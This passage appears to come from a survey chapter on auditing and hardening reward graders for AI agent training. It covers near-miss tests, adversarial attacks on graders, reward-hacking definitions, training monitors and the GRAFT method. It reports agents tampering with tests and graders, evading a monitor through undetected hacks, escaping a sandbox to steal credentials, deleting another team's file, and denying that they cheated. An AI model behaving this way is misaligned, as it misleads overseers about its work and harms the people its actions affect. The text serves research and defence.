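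| | Tasks | Share of all 731 | Share of the 286 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% | 100% |
| Broken, according to agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 69.9% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 87.1% |

OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The percentages here describe the whole public set, because the filter screened every task. But neither review examined the 445 unflagged tasks, which are counted as sound, so the true rate is higher if the filter missed any faults.

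The audit found the same two faults as before. It lists narrow tests as "overly strict tests", and tests that require something the instruction omits as "underspecified prompts". It also found misleading instructions and tests with low coverage, which pass incomplete work. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Agents helping to audit a reward may therefore be more likely to overlook false positives.

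### Near-misses

A near-miss is an attempt that is almost right but should fail. The builder usually makes one by removing a step from the reference solution or changing a value in it. For Rossi's exchange, the builder could leave out the thermostat, choose the wrong model, or charge a card that isn't Rossi's.

Zhang and colleagues made such edits for τ²-bench. The grader passed every test on 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, and on those tasks it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average. They also tested DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten tests, by removing one block of changes at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks.

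Someone has to check that a near-miss solution is really wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the tests accepted 44 of 133 cut or corrupted versions of the reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues examined these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement, in some cases because the edit had removed only a printed message. The other ten exposed faults in the graders of six tasks.

The set of test attempts may also be incomplete. To find gaps, Zhang and colleagues delete one check at a time from the grader and grade all the attempts again. If no verdict changes, the attempts don't test that check, and the builder needs another near-miss whose verdict depends on it.

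Most near-misses leave something out, but an agent can also do everything requested and then something extra. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested both kinds of error. AppWorld's tests correctly rejected all 168 attempts with missing or incorrect work. Abrich also repeated the final write in a correct attempt on each of 48 tasks, and 39 of these attempts passed. In 33 of them, the repeated call seems to have changed nothing, but the other six were false positives.

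Three of the six come from a task in which the agent must request payment from colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. An agent that sends one of them twice also passes, because the tests match requests by recipient and don't count them. Group-relative training would give the correct attempt and the one with the duplicate the same reward, so it would not discourage the duplicate.

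With one count added to the tests for each type of task, the new versions caught all six duplicates and still passed 13 earlier agent attempts that the original tests had accepted. In one of those 13, the agent had also started playing music that nobody had asked for, and neither version of the tests detected it.

WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, had a similar gap. Its grader uses a script in the page to record changes to fields outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page and erases that record. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 attempts that had filled in an extra field. Running it after every field caught many of these errors, but the grader still passed all eight attempts that filled in an extra text or reference field last.

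### Agents that attack the grader

Edits like these find only the kinds of fault the builder has thought of. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues tried an empty patch and, where possible, a reference patch with one line missing. The tests rejected every patch tried on 138 of 140 tasks and gave inconsistent results on the other two. For 49 tasks from the same benchmark, Rajan instead asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. One model succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%), and a newer one on about 58%.

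In Rajan's method, the attacking model reads the bug report, the tests and part of the correct patch. Other programs then run the proposed patch and the reference patch on the same new inputs, and the attack counts only if the results differ. This comparison is necessary because the model may solve the task by accident. When the newer model could not see any of the correct patch, 31% of its passing "attacks" were the correct fix.

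A patch that differs from the reference may still be correct, since two good fixes can disagree on a case the bug report leaves open. If Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used three leading models to attack 1,968 command-line tasks. The attackers could not see the grading code. A model judge then separated real solutions from attempts that had passed without doing the work. The table sets their yield beside Rajan's:

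| Audit | Tasks attacked | Attackers saw the tests? | Tasks with a wrong attempt that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified, older attacker | Yes | 11 of 49 |
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified, newer attacker | Yes | 28 or 29 of 49 in each run |
| Rajan | SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version | In one of two attacks | 23 of 100 |
| Rajan | DeepSWE 1.1 | In one of two attacks | 9 of 112 |
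| Rajan | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | In one of two attacks | 2 of 62 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Five sets of command-line tasks | No | 323 of 1,968 |

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher yields. Its auditing agent, BenchJack, reads a benchmark's code, looks for eight common kinds of flaw, and builds a working exploit. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task, partly because it looked for weaknesses in the machinery that all of a benchmark's tasks share, such as a grader that runs where the agent can alter it. One such weakness can compromise every task, however good the individual tests are.

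An attack's success rate therefore depends on the attacker's ability and what the attacker can see. It also measures what is possible rather than what agents usually do. To estimate how agents usually behave, Rajan examined attempts that had passed their tests and been included in an open coding model's training data. Of 873 patches written differently from the reference, 169 also behaved differently on a case in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. No person checked these labels, and a second model reviewer called 32 more of the patches wrong.

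Attacks and near-misses also find different faults in a grader. Agents that attacked the graders in a science benchmark, which check outputs such as fitted parameters, scored zero on all 61 tasks they finished. Rajan then made near-misses by damaging correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, for example by rescaling the numbers or adding noise. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results, and the attacks had exposed none of these five.

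### Repairing a grader without breaking it

Tightening a grader to fix a false positive may make it reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues handle this with three agents. One attacks the grader, another changes it to block the attack, and a third tries to solve the task properly. They keep the change only if the third agent's solution passes.

This process cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on the graphics-chip tasks of KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench. The KernelBench run used the reference solution instead of a solving agent to save computation. As a result, one change blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that the reference solution did not use. The tests for other correct solutions therefore have to run again after every repair.

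BenchJack can also repair the weaknesses it finds. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10%.

A model's rating of a repair is not enough to show that the repair works. In Rajan's experiments, a model judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by new tests, but running those tests on the correct patch and on the attacks confirmed only one of the seven repairs.

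Builders also need to know whether a repaired grader will resist attackers stronger than those that helped repair it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests its repaired graders against stronger models that had no part in the repairs. Rajan reports that the paper's method, which runs the grader in an isolated environment, reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

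### Repeated grading

Grading the same attempt several times shows whether the score depends on chance. The model judge in MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded identical input twice, even with its randomness setting at zero. Grading programs can also give inconsistent results, for example when a test depends on timing. Zhang and colleagues excluded three DeepSWE tasks because the reference solution did not get the same verdict across three runs.

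Three matching verdicts are weak evidence that a grader is reliable. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on a tenth of its runs, the chance that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. With ten runs, the chance falls to 35%.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the verdict is right. The instructions for the MCP-Atlas judge allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but the judge rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. A judge that made those mistakes on every run would score perfectly on agreement, although consistent errors tend to do more harm in training than random ones.

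### Solving the task from the instruction

A person who attempts the task without seeing the tests or the reference solution will run into requirements missing from the instruction. In the pylint task, the person would have no reason to choose the name `get_annotation`. Reviewing the task is an easier but weaker check, because a reviewer who has read the tests already knows what they require. The engineers in OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit saw the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they judged a task.

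Few builders can have people solve every training task, so the Qwen Team uses its auditing agent to review the tasks instead. The agent rates the instruction's clarity on a four-point scale and decides whether the tests require what the instruction does, more than it does, or less. A majority vote across several such reviews determines the final verdict.

Tasks collected from public code can be badly flawed, as the team's examples show. One task's instruction is just "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for unrelated operators. Another instruction refers to comments in a private Slack channel. A third describes a failed import, but its tests cover only unrelated physics calculations. A fourth task's tests require the exact wording of a message, including a spelling mistake.

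The table splits the agent's agreement with people's labels into precision and recall. Precision is the share of tasks it approved that people also approved, and recall is the share of tasks people approved that it approved too. (This assumes that the team counts a sound task as a positive, as its labels suggest.)

| What the agent had | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
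|---|---|---|
| Instruction, code and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Worked examples as well | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Worked examples and the reference solution | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Even when the agent had the reference solution, people considered the tests a poor match for about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it approved. The agent is therefore useful for filtering a large collection, but not reliable enough to certify a single task.

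The team also compared task quality with how often one of its smaller models solved each task. Flawed tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, while most of the tasks it solved often were sound. OpenAI likewise found a high fault rate among tasks that o3 often failed. A pass rate of zero may therefore mean that a task is broken rather than hard. Discarding every unsolved task would remove these flawed tasks, but also the hard, valid ones that a better agent could learn from.

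The opposite problem is a task that an agent can complete without the ability it is meant to exercise. Tian and colleagues' tasks depend on private conventions in a short document, so they tested for this problem by giving an agent the same instruction with and without the document. Over 15 tasks with five attempts each, the agent passed 68.0% of attempts with the document and none without it. On one task they also tried a plausible document with the wrong conventions, and all five attempts failed.

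The result is convincing for the whole set but less so for any single task, because a true pass rate of 30% would still produce five failures in a row 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Tian and colleagues also stress that passing this test does not show that a task is useful for training.

### A short training run

The last test is to train an agent briefly and measure the result with something other than the reward, because the reward can rise either when the agent does better work or when it gets better at exploiting the grader. Where possible, the separate measure should use a different kind of grader. For example, the agent trained on Corecraft's rubrics also improved on Toolathlon, which uses programs to check outcomes.

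The Qwen Team ran this kind of test when it compared training with and without the tasks its auditing agent had rejected. Filtering out those tasks helped on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audits found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, which makes the scores themselves less trustworthy. The comparison is still useful because both versions of the model faced the same tests.

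A pilot without any training can expose some of the same faults with less computation. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to improve published scientific models, using the original code and data. The agent gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data. The researchers then rebuilt their tasks and included a task only if they could reproduce the published result and two reviewers agreed that the environment matched the paper. They also hid the test data from the agent and had a separate agent do the scoring. Auditing agents that caught every known case of gaming from the pilot found none in the later runs.

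Training can expose faults in a reward that a pilot does not, because it strengthens any behaviour that scores well. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for general assistants, reports that when its grader was used as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the model judge, which then passed bad attempts. Adding a check on the agent's writing style stopped this.

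A short run can miss rare exploits. Suppose an agent finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. A trial of 100 updates with 64 attempts each includes 6,400 attempts, so there is a 53% chance that the exploit never appears. In a full run of 100,000 attempts, it is almost certain to appear, and the agent can then learn from it.

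## How training pulls the reward away from the intended outcome

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so exploiting a rare fault in the grader can become the agent's usual way of working. The score then rises while the results stay the same or get worse. Reward drift is a widening gap between what gets rewarded and the intended outcome. Training causes it mainly through reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without achieving the intended outcome. For example, an agent might repeat lookups to collect progress bonuses, or pad its code to get a higher score from a judge.

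### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two rewards: the true reward, which measures the intended outcome, and the proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on. A policy π is a way of choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

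J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score but makes the results worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The first draft of the grader for Yusuf Rossi's exchange checks only the order's status. An agent that always exchanges only the keyboard scores 1 on average but never succeeds. An agent that exchanges both items half the time and otherwise gives up scores 0.5 on average and succeeds 50% of the time. Training that moves the agent from the second policy to the first doubles its average score while lowering its success rate from 50% to 0%.

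A proxy reward can leave out part of what the owner wants and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. If it gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

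Most of this tolerance disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 but a true reward of 1.5. The same proxy is now hackable because it ranks the first behavior above the second, while the true reward ranks them the other way.

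Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. When an agent can follow any stochastic policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This holds even among only the policies that score close to the maximum. The result is relevant to language models because they sample their words, although the proof covers only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

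Hackability does not mean that hacking will happen. The definition asks only whether a harmful improvement in the score exists, not whether training would find it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider it too strict and define hacking relative to a base policy, such as the agent before training. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

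J_true(π*) < J_true(π_base),

where π* is the best policy according to the proxy.

The two definitions can conflict. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 20% of attempts before training, and afterwards passes 60% and truly succeeds in 25%. If the trained policy is the best one for the proxy, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because true success rose, even though more than half the passes are wrong. They would call it hacking if true success had fallen to 15%. People who work on agents usually apply the term to single attempts instead, and would call any pass obtained by tampering with the tests a hack.

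### Grader errors, misreadings and permitted shortcuts

*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive in which the agent actively exploits a weakness or a leak, whereas ordinary false positives come from weak tests. The distinction is useful, but an agent can hack a reward without reasoning about how it is scored. For example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can learn a habit of marking difficult tests as "skip".

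For a task to fix a bug in a program, the cases look like this:

| Case | What the agent does | Intended outcome achieved? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grader error | Tries to fix the bug but misses a case that the tests also miss | No | Better tests |
| Reward hacking | Changes the tests so that they always pass | No | Protect the tests and stop rewarding the change |
| Honest misreading | Follows a reasonable reading of the instruction that its writer did not intend | No | A clearer instruction |
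| Permitted shortcut | Installs a newer library that already has the fix, where the task allows this | Yes | None |

A missed case becomes reward hacking if training teaches the agent to miss such cases because doing so is easier and still passes the check. Whether a shortcut is permitted depends on the purpose of the task. A working engineer may look up a published fix, but an agent that does so in training gets a reward for finding a patch when the task was meant to exercise its debugging.

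### The chess engine

Whether a model has hacked its reward can depend on how one phrase in the instruction is read. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played separate games against a strong chess program, with access to the chess engine Stockfish. The instruction said the test was of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The model used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

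Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or tools. The model read it at the start of each of five games, did not use the engine, and lost every time. Five games are weak evidence, because a model that still used the engine in 40% of games would have an 8% chance of avoiding it in all five. But three shorter definitions had the same effect in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the instruction, with no separate file, reduced engine use to one game in ten.

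The formal definition doesn't determine whether the original 20 games were hacks, because it takes the true reward as given and the instruction didn't specify it. Using the engine scores about 0.95 and playing unaided scores about 0. If the testers wanted to know how well the model plays unaided, a game played with the engine is worthless to them and the reward is hackable. If they count the tools the model can find as part of its ability, using the engine is a permitted shortcut. The moves and score are the same either way.

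Hoang concludes that the results weaken the claim that the model knowingly broke a rule, but accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. The definition also comes close to a prohibition, because it tells the model to rely on its own mind. The change in behaviour could therefore mean that the model had misunderstood, or that it had understood and needed a firmer rule. Both explanations are consistent with the model not mentioning the engine.

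In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a system needing such precise wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try 41 versions of the instruction and see which worked, but someone using an agent for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

Clearer wording would not be enough in training either, because the grader would still reward a win with the engine. If the agent used the engine in one game in ten, 57% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one engine game. If an engine game were the group's only win, training would reinforce it, and the agent would learn to ignore the definition. To prevent this, the grader would have to check how the agent chose its moves.

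### Can a fixed reward survive a stronger agent?

The Qwen Team's claim in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve rests on three premises:

1. Every grader is a proxy, because people cannot state everything they want in advance.
2. Training on a proxy rewards an agent for exploiting the differences between the proxy and what people want.
3. A more capable agent finds more of these differences, so the gap grows.

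The first premise does not hold for every task. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid completely, and the check stays correct however good the agent becomes. The agent might attack the computer that runs the check, but isolating the grader addresses that. The premise is much more plausible for office and software tasks.

The second premise correctly describes the incentive, but the Qwen Team goes further and calls hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not establish this. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite an earlier study in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Training also starts from a particular model and strengthens what that model already does, rather than searching every policy.

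Laidlaw and colleagues turn this last point into a method. They subtract a penalty from the proxy for moving away from the base policy, and prove that the true reward must then improve by at least a certain amount. The reasoning behind such a bound is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and call them p for the proxy and t for the true reward. If their correlation is r, then

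p = r·t + √(1 − r²)·w,

where w is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward. Training can raise p by raising t, which is good, or by raising w, which is hacking. A policy can raise the average of w by at most √χ², where χ² measures the distance from the base policy. For each kind of behaviour, square its new frequency and divide by its old one, then add up the results and subtract 1. Rearranging gives

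average t ≥ [average p − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

Language model training usually penalizes a different measure of distance, the KL divergence, and this choice affects how strongly rare exploits are discouraged. Suppose honest training raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 60%. The χ² divergence is then 1.0 and the KL divergence is 0.38. If an agent instead raises its use of an exploit from one attempt in 10,000 to half of all attempts, the χ² divergence is about 2,500, but the KL divergence is only 3.9. The exploit's penalty is therefore about 2,500 times that of the honest improvement under χ², but only about ten times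 under KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty improved the true reward in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences. None of these involved an agent working on a computer for hours. The method also penalizes an honest technique that the untrained agent uses once in 10,000 attempts as much as an equally rare exploit. Keeping the agent close to its starting behavior can therefore keep a fixed reward valid for longer, but it restricts how much a stronger agent can learn.

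The evidence on the third premise is mixed. In Zhang's small programming models, the rate of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, but Rajan's newer attacking model fooled the tests on far more tasks than the older one did. An agent's ability to exploit a reward is also distinct from its inclination to do so, since a stronger agent can find more exploits but may better understand what people want. Discussing security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic states that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

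The universal claim is therefore too strong. A fixed reward can stay valid if the task is completely specified and the agent cannot access the grader. For most agent tasks, though, the argument is a good reason to retest the reward whenever the agent becomes much more capable.

### A monitor that changes with the agent

The Qwen Team's main evidence comes from training coding agents. Before training, the team removed later commits, which could reveal the fix, from each repository's history and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often the agents still behaved suspiciously and how often those attempts passed. The overall pass rate was 60.0%.

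| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the solution to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

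The team takes the low pass rates of attempts involving tampering as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the benefit. But agents may tamper mostly on tasks they cannot solve, in which case the low pass rates reflect the tasks' difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same task would be more informative, and group-relative training also responds to differences between such attempts. The pass rate for retrieving the original solution is easier to interpret, because a copied fix should pass.

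The team then added a monitor to training. It records each attempt's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final patch, and compares them with a list of forbidden patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. If an action matches a pattern, its text is penalized. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent checks a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, giving priority to those that passed and those that triggered the monitor. Shortcuts that recur are added to the list for the next stage.

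Without the monitor, the ordinary test score could keep rising while clean passes (those that do not trigger the monitor) fell sharply late in training. With it, clean passes stayed higher throughout. The table gives the final results, with total passes calculated as clean plus flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes without / with monitor | Flagged passes without / with monitor | Total passes without / with monitor |
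|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% / 64.98% | 41.35% / 0.70% | 77.8% / 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% / 66.33% | 23.76% / 0.84% | 74.5% / 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% / 50.27% | 20.61% / 0.13% | 54.0% / 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% / 60.53% | 28.57% / 0.56% | 68.8% / 61.1% |

Total passes were almost eight percentage points lower on average when the agent was trained with the monitor. A developer who looked only at the test score would have chosen the agent trained without it, even though about 42% of that agent's passes involved a flagged shortcut.

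Clean passes rose because far fewer attempts triggered a flag, not because unflagged attempts passed more often, so the rise does not show that the agent became better at fixing bugs. Without the monitor, 37.8% of attempts triggered a flag, and about 65% of the rest passed. With it, 1.3% triggered a flag, and about 61% of the rest passed. This comparison is imperfect because the unflagged attempts in the run without the monitor may have been at easier tasks. Some flagged passes may also have been sound work by an agent that looked at the original fix but did not need it.

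A larger problem is that the monitor both shapes the training and determines which passes count as clean. If an agent learned a shortcut missing from the list, its passes would count as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but the reviewing agent can overlook the same shortcuts. A stronger test would use something the monitor does not control, such as new tasks without network access or a human review of unflagged passes.

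### When penalties teach hidden hacks

Penalising the hacks a monitor detects can strengthen the reinforcement of those it misses. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three use a hack the monitor can detect, one uses a hack it cannot, one solves the task honestly and three fail. With no penalty, five attempts score 1, the average is 0.625, and each of the five gets an advantage of +0.375. If the monitor reduces the scores of the three detected hacks to 0, the average falls to 0.25, and the advantage of both the honest solution and the undetected hack doubles to +0.75.

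*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this effect with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. It returned both a solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number appears once, or changing the problem to an easier one. A monitor detected only the first method.

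Before this training, about 5% of the model's attempts were hacks. Ordinary training led it to replace the test in most attempts. When training included a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Someone relying on the monitor would have seen no hacks.

Their alternative is GRAFT, which uses the monitor to decide where the model learns something instead of what it gets a reward for. It works in four steps:

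1. Add two small sets of new parameters to the model, a "retain" set and a "forget" set, and freeze the original model.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both sets active and leave every reward as it is, including the rewards for hacks.
3. When the monitor flags an attempt, update only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise, update both sets.
4. After training, delete the forget set.

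The method also trains the model with only the retain set active, on separate tasks that do not allow the hacks. This keeps the model working well in the form people will use.

During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget set of parameters, hacks of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they instead updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so deleting parameters was not enough by itself.

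One likely reason is that the model had no incentive to look for hidden hacks, since the detectable one still earned reward. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments the model used undetectable hacks throughout training and the method still reduced them. In one of these experiments, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a bonus for using certain words. The monitor caught "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". Penalties led the model to write "indeed" consistently. The forget set may have learned something general enough to cover the undetected word, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence on the mechanism as limited.

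If the model hacks in every attempt, the method has no honest solutions to train on. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and be lost when it is removed, and undetected kinds of hacks can survive if the forget set learns only the detected kind. In two of six small test environments, skipping the training that uses only the retain set reduced performance on the real task to near zero.

The evidence is also narrow. The reinforcement learning experiments used single replies, models of at most 8 billion parameters and simple programmed monitors, in settings that Ward and colleagues chose because penalties failed there. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long coding attempts, but by imitation. When explicitly asked to cheat, that model cheated in none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model cheated in about 30%. Without that request, it did no better than several simpler methods,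 and each method had only one training run.

The penalties in the GRAFT experiments failed because the monitor could never detect some hacks. The Qwen Team kept adding to its monitor's list, so these results do not show that its monitor was a mistake. It is still unclear whether the list can grow as fast as an agent finds new shortcuts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may miss hacks later. A developer with several monitors can use the most reliable ones for penalties and the others to direct updates.

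### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A hack that affects only its own task wastes training, but the problem is more serious if a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also becomes less trustworthy elsewhere. Anthropic reported this kind of spread in November 2025. Its researchers first trained a model on ordinary text mixed with 1% invented documents, which described weaknesses in the company's real coding environments. One weakness was that a program could exit early with a success code, which made the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model in those environments with reinforcement learning.

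Models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, according to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper also reports some misalignment of this kind outside a company's production systems. The invented documents made hacking more likely than it would normally be, and Anthropic found no misalignment on the same tests in two Claude models it had released. The experiment therefore shows what can follow from hacking, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

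In a later experiment from August 2026, cited by Ward and colleagues, Anthropic trained a much larger model in 80 production environments with known weaknesses. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The original model never made such attacks, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of flawed rewards from the effect of additional training. The trained model also appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader, which suggests that it had learned to pursue high scores without becoming hostile in general.

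Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured that tendency directly in July 2026. They call it reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model late in training answered "4" when a request for a random odd number came with a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward coding style A and that OpenAI's leadership prefers style B. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second does. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 35%, the gap is 45 percentage points in the graders' favour. Giving the leadership the opposite preference helps rule out that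 the model simply writes in whichever style it has read about.

The gap grew from early to late versions of OpenAI's o3 during a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The gaps stayed small when the experiment compared other authorities with one another. The late version's honesty, including whether it kept a promise not to use a restricted tool, also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

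These o3 results link reward-seeking to reinforcement learning, but they do not show that flawed rewards caused it. Two other models, which Redwood Research had trained to hack, offer more direct evidence. One had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for its unmodified version, while the other's gap changed far less. Reward-seeking still differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make traits like reward-seeking more common, which could help separate the possible causes.

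These tendencies are hard to detect before release. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits missed the severe misalignment behind its security incidents. It has since added tests for such behaviour and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage it.

### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks by the AI security company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

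OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The ranking compares companies at one moment, so it does not show that cheating has declined. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Some researchers would call that a harmful side effect rather than a hack.

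Other tests found higher rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that most would not admit it when asked. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. Gray Swan gave those two models the same score, so how the models compare also depends on the scenarios.

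A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instruction began by identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same opening barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a few days' work.

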